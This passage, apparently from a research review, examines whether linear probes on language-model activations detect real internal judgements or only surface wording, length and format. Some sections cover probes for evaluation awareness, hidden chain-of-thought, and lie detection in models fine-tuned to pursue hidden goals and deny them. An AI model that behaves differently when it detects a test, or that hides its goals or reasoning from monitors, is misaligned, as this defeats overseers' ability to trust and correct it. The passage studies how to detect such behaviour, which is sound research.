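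A pilot with four commercial models suggests that misplaced thresholds and inverted rankings can both occur on the same task. Each model labelled at most 16% of the AI-written chat messages as AI, even though the messages came from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings still tended to rank AI messages above human ones, with AUCs from 0.69 to 0.90 depending on the prompt, which suggests a misplaced threshold. GPT-5.4-mini's AUCs were between 0.20 and 0.34, so it tended to rank human messages above AI ones, which a misplaced threshold cannot explain. The inversion may therefore be weaker in more capable models.

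### Three objections from the same data

The probes show that the activations retained useful features of the wording, but not that the network had combined those features into a judgement about who wrote each text. The word "represented" may suggest such a judgement, but baselines that used none of the network's processing could also distinguish the texts. A classifier that used only word frequencies reached a d' of 1.73 on the chats, higher than the median probe, and an AUC of at least 0.99 on the other two collections. Averaging the vectors that enter the first layer gave a d' of 1.48 on the chats.

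This weakens the idea of a hidden judgement but doesn't affect the argument about thresholds, because the information was available, whatever its source, and the margins still ranked the texts in reverse order.

The probes also transferred poorly between kinds of text. When Laubrock trained a probe on newspaper passages and tested it unchanged on chats, d' had the wrong sign, with a median of about −0.5 in the Gemma 3 models and similar values in Qwen3. Probes trained on chats transferred to the newspaper passages with the right sign, but weakly. Classifiers trained on the words or characters of a separate set of news articles also ranked the chats in reverse, so the reversal comes from the texts rather than the networks.

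*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar reversal. In Nemotron3-49B, a direction calibrated on two benchmarks separated the test cases of a third with an AUC of about 0.3. Because this is well below the chance level of 0.5, the direction still separated the cases, but with the opposite sign from the calibration benchmarks.

Below-chance answers may therefore come from a fixed rule, such as "formal writing is AI writing", which would be less surprising than a model reaching a correct judgement and then reversing it in its output. A model with this rule will do well where the AI texts are more formal and badly where they are not. "Misread" describes this case only loosely, since the model may detect formality accurately but treat it as evidence for the wrong class.

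The third objection is that the model's answers often varied little from text to text. In 23 of the 36 conditions with the plain prompt, it gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, so a negative d' usually did not mean that many answers were reversed. In some base models the answer also depended heavily on the order of the options. OLMo 2 called 89% of the chats AI with one order and none with the other.

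For those constant answers, the threshold was the immediate problem. Correcting it would have exposed the second problem, an ordering at or below chance. Only three comparisons had answers that varied both before and after post-training. Post-training lowered d' by 0.45 to 0.95 in all three, which is reassuring, but the sample is small and comes from two Gemma models.

### Negated statements

A second task gives a cleaner example, and post-training had the opposite effect on it. Laubrock asked the models whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. The statements came in 748 pairs, each with one true and one false statement that differed in one fact. Word frequencies should be less useful here, because a statement's truth depends on the combination of city and country.

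In every base model, a probe ordered essentially all the pairs correctly, which corresponds to the highest measurable d' of 4.54. The answers varied far more:

| Model | Answers, base | Answers, post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |

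The base versions of Apertus and OLMo 2 answered "False" to nearly everything, with criteria of 3.0 and 2.6. Moving the threshold would have helped OLMo 2 somewhat but made Apertus worse than chance, so their similar answers may not reflect the same fault. The Gemma results are less certain because the base models gave only 18% to 32% of their probability to the two permitted answers.

To see what might have driven the base models' answers, Laubrock trained a probe on ordinary statements such as "The city of Bokaro is in India" and applied it to the negated ones, where its d' was −1.43 in Apertus and −1.28 in OLMo 2. The probe had apparently learned to detect whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the word "not". The base models' answers may also have depended on this association, but the study did not test this item by item. After fine-tuning, d' for the same kind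 of probe had the correct sign in both models.

Post-training helped where the answers fell short of the probes. On simple statements about miscellaneous facts, d' was already 1.79 for OLMo 2's answers and 2.15 for the probe, and post-training changed little. The limit there seems to have been the information in the model.

The results for hotel reviews were less clear. Probes separated real reviews from invented ones with a d' of 2.5 to 3.0, while the models' answers never exceeded a d' of 0.86. Most of the base models' judgements depended on whether a review was positive, which has nothing to do with whether it is real. Post-training largely removed this dependence in every model except OLMo 3, but it did not produce good judgements.

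### When accuracy alone is not enough

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, found a related failure on 80 causal questions whose premises contradicted common sense, such as that smoking prevents lung cancer. They trained probes on questions that agreed with common sense and tested them on these 80. The probes gave the right answer at least 96.9% of the time in all eight models, while the models' own accuracy was between 35.0% and 52.5%.

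Most of those accuracies could come from a misplaced threshold. A model that always said "yes" would score 47.5%, because "yes" was correct for that share of the questions. If the variances are equal and d' is positive, no threshold gives an expected accuracy below that. The lowest result, 35%, therefore suggests inverse ordering, but only weakly, because it is the minimum of eight results on 80 questions each. The AUC of the models' yes-or-no margins would be more informative.

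Ding and Zhang also took 42 questions that Qwen2.5 7B had answered wrongly and replaced the model's late-layer activation at the last token with one from a matched commonsense question. This corrected 57% of the answers, while changing only the activation's position along their causal direction had almost no effect. However, an activation that late in the network probably contains the matched question's answer as well as its evidence, so we cannot tell which of the two corrected the answers.

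Evidence can also disappear before it reaches the output. *Beyond the Transcript* (2026) reports that a probe at layer 4 of Gemma-4 12B, a model that accepts audio, identified pitch with 97.9% accuracy, while the model's answers were at chance. The probe's accuracy declined in later layers for some acoustic properties but stayed high for others. At the last layer, it could still identify with 96.2% accuracy which word a speaker had prolonged, but the model answered correctly only 37.1% of the time, against a chance rate of 25%. A probe at an early layer cannot show whether evidence is lost in a later layer or is still present but not used in the output.

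### Finding the change with stitching and patching

Probes cannot show which part of a network makes the answers better or worse. To find out, Laubrock used *model stitching* on OLMo 2 and Apertus, taking the first few layers from either the base or the fine-tuned version of each model and the remaining layers from the other version. The two versions start from the same weights, so the upper layers can usually use the activations they receive. If fine-tuning had changed only the final step that produces an answer, the upper layers would determine how well the combined model performed.

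The lower layers mattered more for authorship. When the first 8 of Apertus's 32 layers came from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned model, d' on the textbook summaries was 0.59, slightly above the base model's 0.43. When the first 8 came from the fine-tuned model and the other 24 from the base model, d' was −0.50. In OLMo 2, using the first 6 layers of the fine-tuned model was enough to produce the full decline.

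For negated statements, the change was in later layers, mostly 9 to 16. Replacing the first 8 layers of fine-tuned OLMo 2 with those of the base model preserved its improvement, but replacing the first 16 removed it. The same was true of Apertus.

These results are limited because stitched models can behave oddly. The d' of −0.50 is well below that of either version of Apertus, and when only the first layer came from the fine-tuned version, d' rose to 0.73, above both. Laubrock found no such overshoot on a control task about factual statements, but the models did well on that task, and judgements near chance may be easier to disturb. On the chats, early layers from the base version could undo the effect of fine-tuning, but that effect could not be produced by using early layers from the fine-tuned version.

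*Activation patching* is more selective. The researcher runs both versions on the same prompt, then replaces one version's activations with the other's at chosen tokens in one layer. Here the main choice was between patching the tokens of the text and patching the tokens after it, which contain the question and the cue for an answer. Information about the text has to pass through those later tokens to affect the answer.

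Swapping the base and fine-tuned models' activations for the text itself, halfway through the network, made almost no difference to authorship judgements. Swapping the activations at the tokens after the text transferred the whole effect of fine-tuning. At these later tokens, base activations raised d' from −0.04 to 0.41 in fine-tuned Apertus, and fine-tuned activations lowered it from 0.43 to −0.42 in the base version. OLMo 2 behaved similarly. This fits the view that fine-tuning changed how later tokens used the representation of the text, but not the representation itself.

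In lower layers, that picture holds for OLMo 2 but not for Apertus, where the activations of the text carried up to 64% of the change. Negated statements are an even clearer exception. In OLMo 2, when only the statement's activations at layer 12 came from the fine-tuned model and everything else came from the base model, 82% of the improvement transferred. The figure was still 75% when the question came after the statement, so the effect did not depend on the model processing the statement with the question already in context. Fine-tuning had changed how OLMo 2 encoded negation, and the base model's upper layers could use the new encoding.

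Laubrock also patched two Gemma 3 models on this task. The corresponding maximum was 45% in Gemma 3 12B, 23% in Apertus and 19% in Gemma 3 4B. In all four models, the improvement came from the tokens after the statement from about the middle of the network on. By then those tokens already contained information from earlier layers, so patching shows where the difference was at a given depth but not which computation created it.

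Probe transfer results are similar for authorship. A probe trained on a base model's activations for the text usually worked almost as well on the post-trained version. At the last token of the prompt, transferred probes did worse, losing between 0.7 and 1.9 units of d' in the upper layers. In several models, even new probes trained on the post-trained version did worse at that token than probes trained on the base model. Post-training in those models had therefore removed some of the evidence at that token as well as changed how the model used it.

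"Readout" in this account includes every step that carries information from the text to the question, as well as the output direction that Villuri and colleagues measured. Some of those steps happen in the first few layers, so correcting only the output weights might not fix errors there.

### Training the readout in a chosen direction

If post-training teaches a model how to use information it already has, its effect on a task should depend on whether the training data includes examples of that task. Laubrock searched the fine-tuning data of OLMo 2 and Apertus and found thousands of requests to judge whether statements were true, but none to judge whether a human or an AI had written a text. This matches the improvement on the first task and the decline on the second, although the search looked for set phrases and may have missed some examples.

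To test the idea directly, Laubrock fine-tuned the base version of OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations and 1,994 judgements about news articles. The labels were correct in one condition and random in another. In a third, they marked the more formal articles as AI-written, regardless of who had written them. The values of d' below are averages over three training runs.

| Added judgements | New articles of the same kind | Newspaper passages | Textbook summaries | Chats |
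|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Correct labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Random labels | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Formality labels | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |

Correct labels made the model good at judging news and textbook summaries, but worse than chance at judging chats. Practice on an unrelated yes-or-no question about the same articles left the authorship judgements near chance. The formality labels helped on the textbook summaries, where AI texts were more formal. Elsewhere, their effects were not reliably different from those of random labels.

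After fine-tuning, the model still had its information about the chats. A new probe trained on them had a d' of 1.32, compared with 1.42 in the base model. A more specific test supports the idea that the answers followed cues from the news. Laubrock trained a probe on the base model to detect AI news and applied it to the individual chats. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the models that had learned from correct labels, and 0.04 with those of the models that had learned from random labels.

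Word frequencies did not fully account for this. A classifier trained on the words of the same articles correlated with the answers at 0.32, which fell to 0.06 after controlling for the probe. The probe's own correlation barely changed when Laubrock controlled for the classifier. So although surface classifiers separate the classes as well as the probes do, the answers followed features in the activations that word counts only partly captured.

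These results provide a possible mechanism for this account. Training can link existing features to an answer, and that link can mislead when the meaning of the features changes. It is less certain that the decline after ordinary post-training happened in the same way. Fine-tuning on the 20,000 conversations alone did not reproduce the decline seen in the official version of OLMo 2, which was trained on about 940,000 conversations with all its weights updated.

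### Directions that detect a concept but suppress it

If a model can use a feature with the wrong sign, adding a direction that detects a concept to the activations might not promote that concept. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, searched for such cases in attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from other tokens. They studied five concepts, including refusal and truthfulness, in three models, and computed the difference-of-means direction for each concept in each head.

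They found "inverted" vectors for all 15 combinations of model and concept. In Qwen 2.5 14B, one such vector detected wealth-seeking answers with an AUC of 0.97, but adding more of it steadily reduced the model's preference for those answers. Inverted vectors also shifted the activations of later attention heads towards their usual values when the concept is absent. That shift, measured before the model generated any text, distinguished 45 inverted vectors from 45 regular ones with an AUC of 0.91.

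Torop and colleagues used the shift to decide which vectors to reverse in an existing steering method, which normally adds every highly discriminative vector with the same sign. The change improved results in 27 of 30 experiments. They picked the three strongest inverted vectors for each combination, so the 45 examples show that such vectors exist but not how common they are.

An inverted vector does not imply that the model as a whole misreads the concept. Suppose two heads have outputs a and b, and the answer margin is

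m = 2a − b

If the concept raises both a and b by 1, it raises the margin by 1, and the model responds correctly. The second head still detects the concept, and adding to its output still lowers the margin. That head could help keep the response from growing too large. Showing that the model misreads the concept would also require the model's unsteered margins to have an AUC below 0.5.

Laubrock had such margins and also tried steering. In 6 of 17 authorship tests, moving the last token's activation towards "AI" made the answer "human" more likely, and the effect was larger than for nearly all the control directions. In all six, the model's answers were already below chance on those texts. The steering result adds little independent evidence, because the direction is the difference between the two class means at the last token. If the answer depends roughly linearly on that activation, steering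 along this direction must reproduce the inverse ordering already visible in the answers.

### Good separation and poor steering

A direction can also separate two outcomes very well while hardly affecting either. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, gave models system prompts that conflicted with the user's request, for example by asking for JSON when the user wanted plain prose. Llama 3.1 8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of conflicts. A probe on its activations predicted with 97% balanced accuracy which instruction the model would follow, compared with 80% for a classifier that used only the type of conflict and how the prompt presented it.

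Three standard ways of building the probe gave almost unrelated directions, with average cosines between 0.02 and 0.30. The researchers then steered the model on four kinds of conflict. Without steering, it followed the system prompt in 13.2% of usable responses.

| Direction added | System prompt followed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Best separation of outcomes | 15.6% |
| Mean of four probes, one per conflict | 53.0% |

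The best-separating direction was Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), which corrects for how activations vary within each class. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that steering with this direction caused refusals and repetitive text. A small example shows one possible reason, which they did not test. Suppose one unit in the network carries the signal plus some noise, and another carries only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second unit from the first to cancel the noise. Adding that probe's direction to the activations therefore also lowers the second unit's activation, even though that unit has no connection with the outcome and may serve some other purpose.

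The mean of the four probes worked better than any one of them, but it had no real effect in two of the eight arrangements, and the steering results come from one model. The labels recorded which instruction the model followed, so the probes detected its decision. The probes could be almost perfectly accurate even if Llama had no representation of which instruction should take priority.

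## The view that many probe results reflect wording, length and other surface features

Under the three accounts so far, an accurate probe detects something the network has computed about its input. A probe could also be accurate because harmful requests contain different words from harmless ones and often differ in length and format. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) tested how well wording and length each separate the harmful and harmless requests that Arditi and colleagues compiled for their work on refusal. A classifier given only which words each request contained had an AUC of 0.993. Length alone gave an AUC of 0.799, or a d' of about 1.2.

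A request conveys harm through its words, so the network may still represent harm even if a word classifier can identify harmful requests. But a probe's high accuracy on the same data cannot show that the network represents harm.

### Random labels as a control

This concern is older than chat models. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. A probe could succeed at this just by memorising each word's usual part of speech, such as noun for "dog". To measure how much a probe could memorise, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same in every sentence, and trained the same kind of probe to predict those tags. The tags were assigned independently of ELMo's training, so the probe could predict them only by learning the tag for each word.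 A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random tags.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the second could have learned most of the task by memorisation. Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. The linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points less selective. Researchers still use the method, for instance in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

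Random labels test whether a probe can memorise arbitrary pairings, but they can't rule out reliance on wording, because wording is correlated with harm. A probe that had learned only that "bomb" and "poison" indicate harm would do well on new requests with real labels and badly on those with random labels, so it would be highly selective even though it depended entirely on vocabulary.

The test also misses a common kind of probe. Researchers often compute a difference-of-means direction from one set of prompts and score it on another. Noël points out that such a direction is never fitted to the data it is scored on, so it cannot memorise the labels. The researcher's freedom is in choosing the prompts that define the direction.

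### Thirty-six ways of announcing a test

Noël examined that freedom in probes for *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers usually build these probes by taking the difference of means between prompts that announce a test and prompts that describe ordinary use. They then measure how well the resulting direction separates other prompts of the two kinds and treat the score as a property of the model. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) found that such scores rose with model size, while Manek (2026) found that they fell.

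Noël wrote six passages that announce a test and six that describe ordinary use, combined them into 36 pairs, and wrapped each pair around the same task text. The score for a pair was the largest distance between the AUC and 0.5 at any layer, measured on a separate set of 400 prompts. The table gives the scores of four Qwen2.5 models for three of the pairs. All three use the same announcement, that human supervisors are watching the session, and differ only in how they describe ordinary use.

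| Ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent midway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A service answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Researchers would conclude that larger models are more aware of being tested if they had written the first description, and less aware if they had written the last. Of the 36 pairs, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. Both published correlations fall within Noël's range, so the passages were not unusually diverse for the field.

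These trends were not just noise, although a correlation over four models is normally weak evidence. When Noël repeatedly split the scoring prompts in half and refitted the trend on each half, the two sets of slopes had a correlation of 0.874, after a correction for the smaller samples. The directions were also stable across task texts. Two built with the same passages from different task texts had a cosine of 0.9995, whereas those built with different passages had a cosine of only 0.37. Both positive and negative trends also appeared in Qwen3 and OLMo 2, although 83% of the pairs in OLMo 2 gave a positive correlation.

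### Why more prompts help and more test items do not

Noël then used generalizability theory, a method from psychological measurement, to estimate where the variation in the scores came from. Suppose several examiners mark essays by the same students. Their marks vary because some students write better, some examiners are stricter, and some examiners prefer particular students' styles. A strict examiner lowers everyone's marks without changing the ranking. But if examiners prefer different students, the ranking depends on who does the marking. Using more examiners would fix this, but asking each student for more essays would not.

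In Noël's experiment, the models are the students, the pairs of passages are the examiners, and the scoring prompts are the essays. Differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance. The interaction between model and passages, which corresponds to examiners preferring different students, was 13.4 times as large as the interaction between model and scoring prompts. For an experiment with k pairs of passages and n samples of scoring prompts, the reliability of a comparison between models is

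reliability = M / (M + F/k + I/n + R/(kn))

where M is the variance between models, F the variance from the interaction of model and passages, I the variance from the interaction of model and scoring prompts, and R the remainder. Noël's results imply that F is about 47 times M. With a single pair of passages, an unlimited supply of scoring prompts removes I and R but leaves F untouched, so the reliability cannot exceed 1/(1 + 47), or about 0.02. Adding pairs of passages divides the largest term instead, and the reliability then approaches 0.54.

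Even 0.54 is below the conventional standard of 0.80. Noël estimates that about nine pairs would meet that standard if models really differ as much as the published scores suggest. OLMo 2 would need ten, based on the differences Noël measured between its models.

The 0.8% figure comes from four models in one family. If those four are about equally aware of tests, differences between them would explain little of the variance even with a perfect instrument. The share was larger in the other families, at 3.2% in Qwen3 and 13.1% in OLMo 2. In a separate analysis, technical choices that papers often leave out, such as which layers to include and which tokens to average over, accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single source.

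Researchers use the same method to build harm and refusal directions. Noël did not vary the framing for those concepts, so the size of the problem there is unknown. However, a comparison of several models' harm directions has the same design weakness if it relies on one set of contrasting prompts.

### A direction with no content

The score in these studies is the AUC's largest distance from 0.5, the chance level, at any layer and in either direction, so even a direction unrelated to evaluation will score above zero. Noël measured how far above zero, using the directions that Manek had released. Manek's method computes a difference between two activations for each of 204 questions and averages the differences. Noël reversed the sign of each difference at random before averaging, which destroys the link to evaluation but leaves the rest of the procedure unchanged.

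These content-free directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores across four models and two prompt formats. For Qwen2.5 7B, the published score was 0.190, while the content-free average was 0.220 with one format and 0.203 with the other. One model scored two standard deviations above its content-free average with the first format, and two others did with the second. Manek's released code contains both formats and does not record which one produced the published results.

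A meaningless direction can separate the prompts because the two kinds differ in so many ways. The 400 scoring prompts consist of synthetic multiple-choice questions on one side and real user requests on the other, and a word classifier separates them with an AUC of 0.993. Their mean activations therefore differ along a great many directions. For a direction w chosen at random, the formula for d' given earlier leads to

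average of d'² ≈ |μ₁ − μ₀|² / tr(Σ)

where tr(Σ) is the total variance within a class, summed over all dimensions. If the class means are far apart relative to that total, most directions will separate the classes a little. Noël's formula predicts an average AUC of 0.570 at a single layer, and the measured average was 0.599. Choosing the best layer then raises the score further.

Noël ran the same check on 11 combinations of model and concept, some involving refusal, and only 3 of the real directions beat their content-free versions by two standard deviations. The refusal results are harder to interpret because the real directions had AUCs near 1, so they had little room to beat the content-free versions. These results do not show that models cannot detect when they are being tested, and Noël does not claim that they do.

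### Format and vocabulary

A four-cell design can show which surface feature a probe depends on. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used prompts with every combination of purpose (evaluation or ordinary use) and format (benchmark or free-form text). One cell contained real user requests that another model had rewritten as benchmark questions. Devbunova trained one probe in the usual way, on benchmark questions and user requests, and another on all four cells. The table shows how often each probe, applied to Llama 3.1 8B, labelled the prompts as evaluations.

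| Prompts | Ordinary training | Training on all four cells |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Free-form prompts from a test set | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The ordinary probe had learned to detect the format. Rewriting the user requests in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe was not detecting formal language.

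Devbunova interprets the last column as evidence that a probe can learn the context once format no longer predicts it. This conclusion is less secure than the first because Devbunova tested the second probe on new prompts from the same four cells it was trained on. The probe could have learned to recognise each cell separately, just as a decoder trained on all the conditions in Bernardi and colleagues' experiment could succeed without any general representation of context. Neither probe labelled any request from AdvBench or HarmBench, two safety benchmarks, as an evaluation.

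XSTest provides a stricter test of whether harmfulness probes rely on vocabulary, because it pairs prompts such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models using some types of XSTest prompt and tested them on the remaining types. The probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUC. On a second set, made up mostly of prompts from the over-refusal benchmark OR-Bench, the lead ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the benign OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful, and Tsatsos concludes that they partly detect the appearance of harm.

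The flagged share is a false-alarm rate, so it also depends on the cut-off, which the probes learned from XSTest. The narrow lead in AUC is the better evidence for Tsatsos's conclusion.

A probe's advantage over a word classifier can also overstate what the probe detects. A classifier trained on word counts cannot use a word that was missing from its training data, whereas a language model has learned in pretraining that "strangle" is related to "kill". The probe may therefore do better on unfamiliar prompts because activations encode the meanings of individual words, even if the network has not classified the request as a whole. The same qualification applies to *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), where a word classifier trained on synthetic conversations did significantly worse than an activation probe on other data sets. A fairer baseline would be a probe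 on a general-purpose text encoder, which also encodes word meanings.

Another approach is to remove the easy cases from the data. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) started with 161,430 harmful prompts and repeatedly kept the half that a word classifier was worst at distinguishing from harmless ones. After further checks, 13,527 prompts remained. This kind of filter may also raise the share of mislabelled prompts, since a harmless prompt labelled harmful is very hard to tell from other harmless prompts. The harm labels came from the original data set, and nobody confirmed them prompt by prompt.

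### Surface features of generated answers

The problem is worse when a probe reads activations from an answer the model has written, because correct and incorrect answers often look different. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri and colleagues also asked models to write the conclusions of logic problems instead of judging given conclusions. They compared probes with a classifier using ten visible features of the answer, including its length, format and completeness.

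When keyword overlap determined which answers counted as correct, the visible features had an AUC of 0.870 on new problems and the probes had 0.856. Two stronger models then relabelled the answers, which cut the share counted as correct from 15.7% to 5.5%. With the new labels, the visible features did better still in Qwen3-4B, with an AUC of 0.947 under a strict definition of correctness and 0.970 under a lenient one, compared with 0.818 and 0.837 for the probes. Adding the probes to the visible features did not improve prediction. The models mostly failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, so many of the errors were easy to see in the answer itself.

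*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports a similar result for detectors of hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. Hallucinated answers tended to be longer. The average length of several sampled answers had an AUC of 0.721 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.713 in Mistral 7B, compared with 0.747 and 0.694 for Eigenscore, a detector computed from activations.

Eigenscore's values also had correlations of 0.83 and 0.89 with answer length. Some correlation is unavoidable because both measures are related to whether the answer is wrong. But with AUCs of about 0.7 and equal numbers of right and wrong answers, that shared relation would produce a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2. The simplest explanation for the rest is that Eigenscore largely measures length.

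### Controlling for length

Prompt length and reply length need different treatment. Prompt length is fixed before the model runs, but reply length depends partly on the model's decision, since refusals are often shorter than full answers.

Reading activations at the last token of the prompt prevents a probe from using the text of the reply, but those activations can still carry information about the reply's length. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much is Left?* that a linear probe can estimate how many tokens remain in a response, in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When a model wrote "Wait" and began to reconsider, the estimate rose by more than 70 tokens on average. Adding the probe's direction to the activations made Llama 3.1 8B write longer answers. A probe for refusal could therefore detect a plan for a short reply before the reply begins.

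Restricting the answer to one token, as in the yes-or-no version of Villuri and colleagues' logic task, fixes the reply's length, but the prompts can still differ in length or difficulty. When the models wrote their own conclusions, a baseline using four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and prompt length, beat every probe that read activations before the answer.

Researchers can balance prompt length by sampling. Devbunova's benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the user requests. Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 bands by length and matched each band with an equal number of user requests of similar length, which gave 1,076 prompts of each kind.

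Padding the shorter prompts is a cruder alternative. *Rift* (2026) compared prompts that told a model to lie with honest ones, using a rank statistic computed from the activations of the whole prompt. The statistic was 49% higher for the lying prompts. Padding the honest prompts to the same length with repeated "Note:" tokens reduced the gap to 33%, so length accounted for about a third of it. The AUC was 1.000 both times and so did not reflect this change. Padding also did not remove the difference in wording, because the lying prompts contained role-play instructions.

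If there are too few examples to match, researchers can divide them by length and analyse each group separately. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) split 50 problems into thirds by the length of the model's written reasoning. Its index of hidden reasoning stayed positive in every third for both models, though the result was not statistically significant in one of these six groups. Length still varies within wide groups, and adjusting further for it lowered the index in all six, in one case from 3.29 to 2.73.

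One way to check whether a probe relies on length is to compare it with a classifier that uses only length. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) trained a probe to predict whether Qwen3-4B would solve a programming task, using the activation at the last token of the prompt. Over 444 tasks, the probe's AUC was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. More flexible models of prompt length did no better. Di Cicco also predicted each dimension of the activation from prompt length, subtracted the prediction, and trained a new probe on what was left. Its AUC was 0.842.

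Most of the signal therefore did not come from a linear effect of length. Di Cicco did not compare the probe with a classifier given the words of the task, so the signal could still have come from other visible signs of a hard problem.

### How regressing out length can remove real signal

Di Cicco's subtraction step, known as regressing out, can also remove too much. Suppose harmful and harmless requests are equally common, and an internal feature separates them with a d' of 2. The harmful requests are also longer by two standard deviations, but within each class the feature is unrelated to length. The feature and length are still correlated across all the requests, because both are higher for harmful ones. A regression of the feature on length therefore has a slope of half a unit per standard deviation of length. Subtracting the fitted values halves the distance between the class means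 and adds noise from length, so d' drops to 0.89 and the AUC falls from 0.92 to 0.74.

Estimating the effect of length within each class avoids this error, because that effect is zero in the example. *The First Token Knows* (2026) used a similar correction to study how a model's confidence in the first token of its answer relates to the answer's length. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the correlations in three models ranged from −0.13 to −0.16, and controlling for whether the answer was correct reduced them to between −0.02 and −0.04. Most of the correlation arose because wrong answers were longer and had lower first-token confidence. On TriviaQA, correlations as strong as −0.18 remained after the same control.

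The problem is more serious when the thing under study affects length. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) examined a training stage that made replies about a tenth as long. Adjusting for reply length reversed the sign of the stage's estimated effect on disclosure. The study rejects that estimate and instead compares replies by the length the model was assigned. Adjusting a refusal probe for reply length would be a similar mistake, because it would remove part of the decision the probe is supposed to detect.

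Length is sometimes a legitimate clue. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) scores texts by how likely they are under different hidden instructions. Regressing out length changed nearly every AUC for single answers by at most 0.01, but one fell from 0.88 to 0.81. The paper keeps the uncorrected scores as its main result because the method is never told which instructions lead to longer answers. This is reasonable for a detector, which only has to be accurate, but the uncorrected scores would not be enough to show that a network represents the intention behind a text.

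### What remains when the surface cues are removed

Some probe results survive strict controls. In the yes-or-no version of the logic task, Villuri and colleagues trained probes on Qwen3-0.6B after removing the premises from the prompt, leaving only the proposed conclusion. A reader can judge whether a conclusion is plausible without seeing its premises, but not whether it is valid. They also replaced the premises with those of another problem.

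| Conclusions tested | Correct premises | No premises |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.962 | 0.817 |
| False ones made by negation | not given | 0.933 |
| False ones made by swapping roles | 0.915 | 0.592 |

With the wrong premises, the overall AUC was 0.828, about the same as with no premises. The probe's d' was 1.3 with the conclusion alone and 2.5 with the full problem, so much of its success did not depend on logic. Negated conclusions were especially easy to spot. But when the false conclusion used the same words as the true one with their roles exchanged, the conclusion alone helped little, while the probe still did well with the premises.

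A larger group of 73 false conclusions reused the words of the true ones, 70 of them exactly. The original probe separated these from true conclusions with an AUC of 0.897. Word counts cannot explain this result, because they are the same for both classes. A classifier based on how many words the conclusion shared with the premises had an AUC of 0.759 on the full set of problems, and one based on a general-purpose text encoder had 0.642. In the maze task, where the proposed position alone gave no information, the probe also found some signal on short paths.

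Laubrock's authorship results are at the other extreme, since word frequencies did about as well as the probes. A probe can identify an author from word choice alone, but it can detect whether a conclusion is valid only if the network has combined the words of the conclusion with the premises.

Comparing models instead of texts controls for wording even more strictly. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained lie-detecting probes on about 153,000 transcripts from a data set that has equal numbers of honest and dishonest transcripts and controls for length and number of messages. They then had two models, fine-tuned to pursue different hidden goals, both deny having one of those goals, so only one model was lying. A probe separated the two with an AUC of 0.995, which no classifier could do using only the text.

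The two models have different weights, however, so their activations may differ for reasons unrelated to lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared denials within each of eight models, some about the model's own goal and some about goals it did not have. This comparison keeps the weights the same, but the goals named in the text still differ. The AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 in five models, 0.81 and 0.83 in two, and 0.63 in one.

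The models' outputs were about as informative as the probe. After each denial, the researchers asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and measured the difference between the log-probabilities of admitting and denying a lie. This difference had a median AUC of 0.913 over the eight models, compared with 0.908 for the probe. So even where surface cues cannot explain a probe's success, the model's output may already contain the evidence the probe detects, as Villuri and colleagues found for logic.

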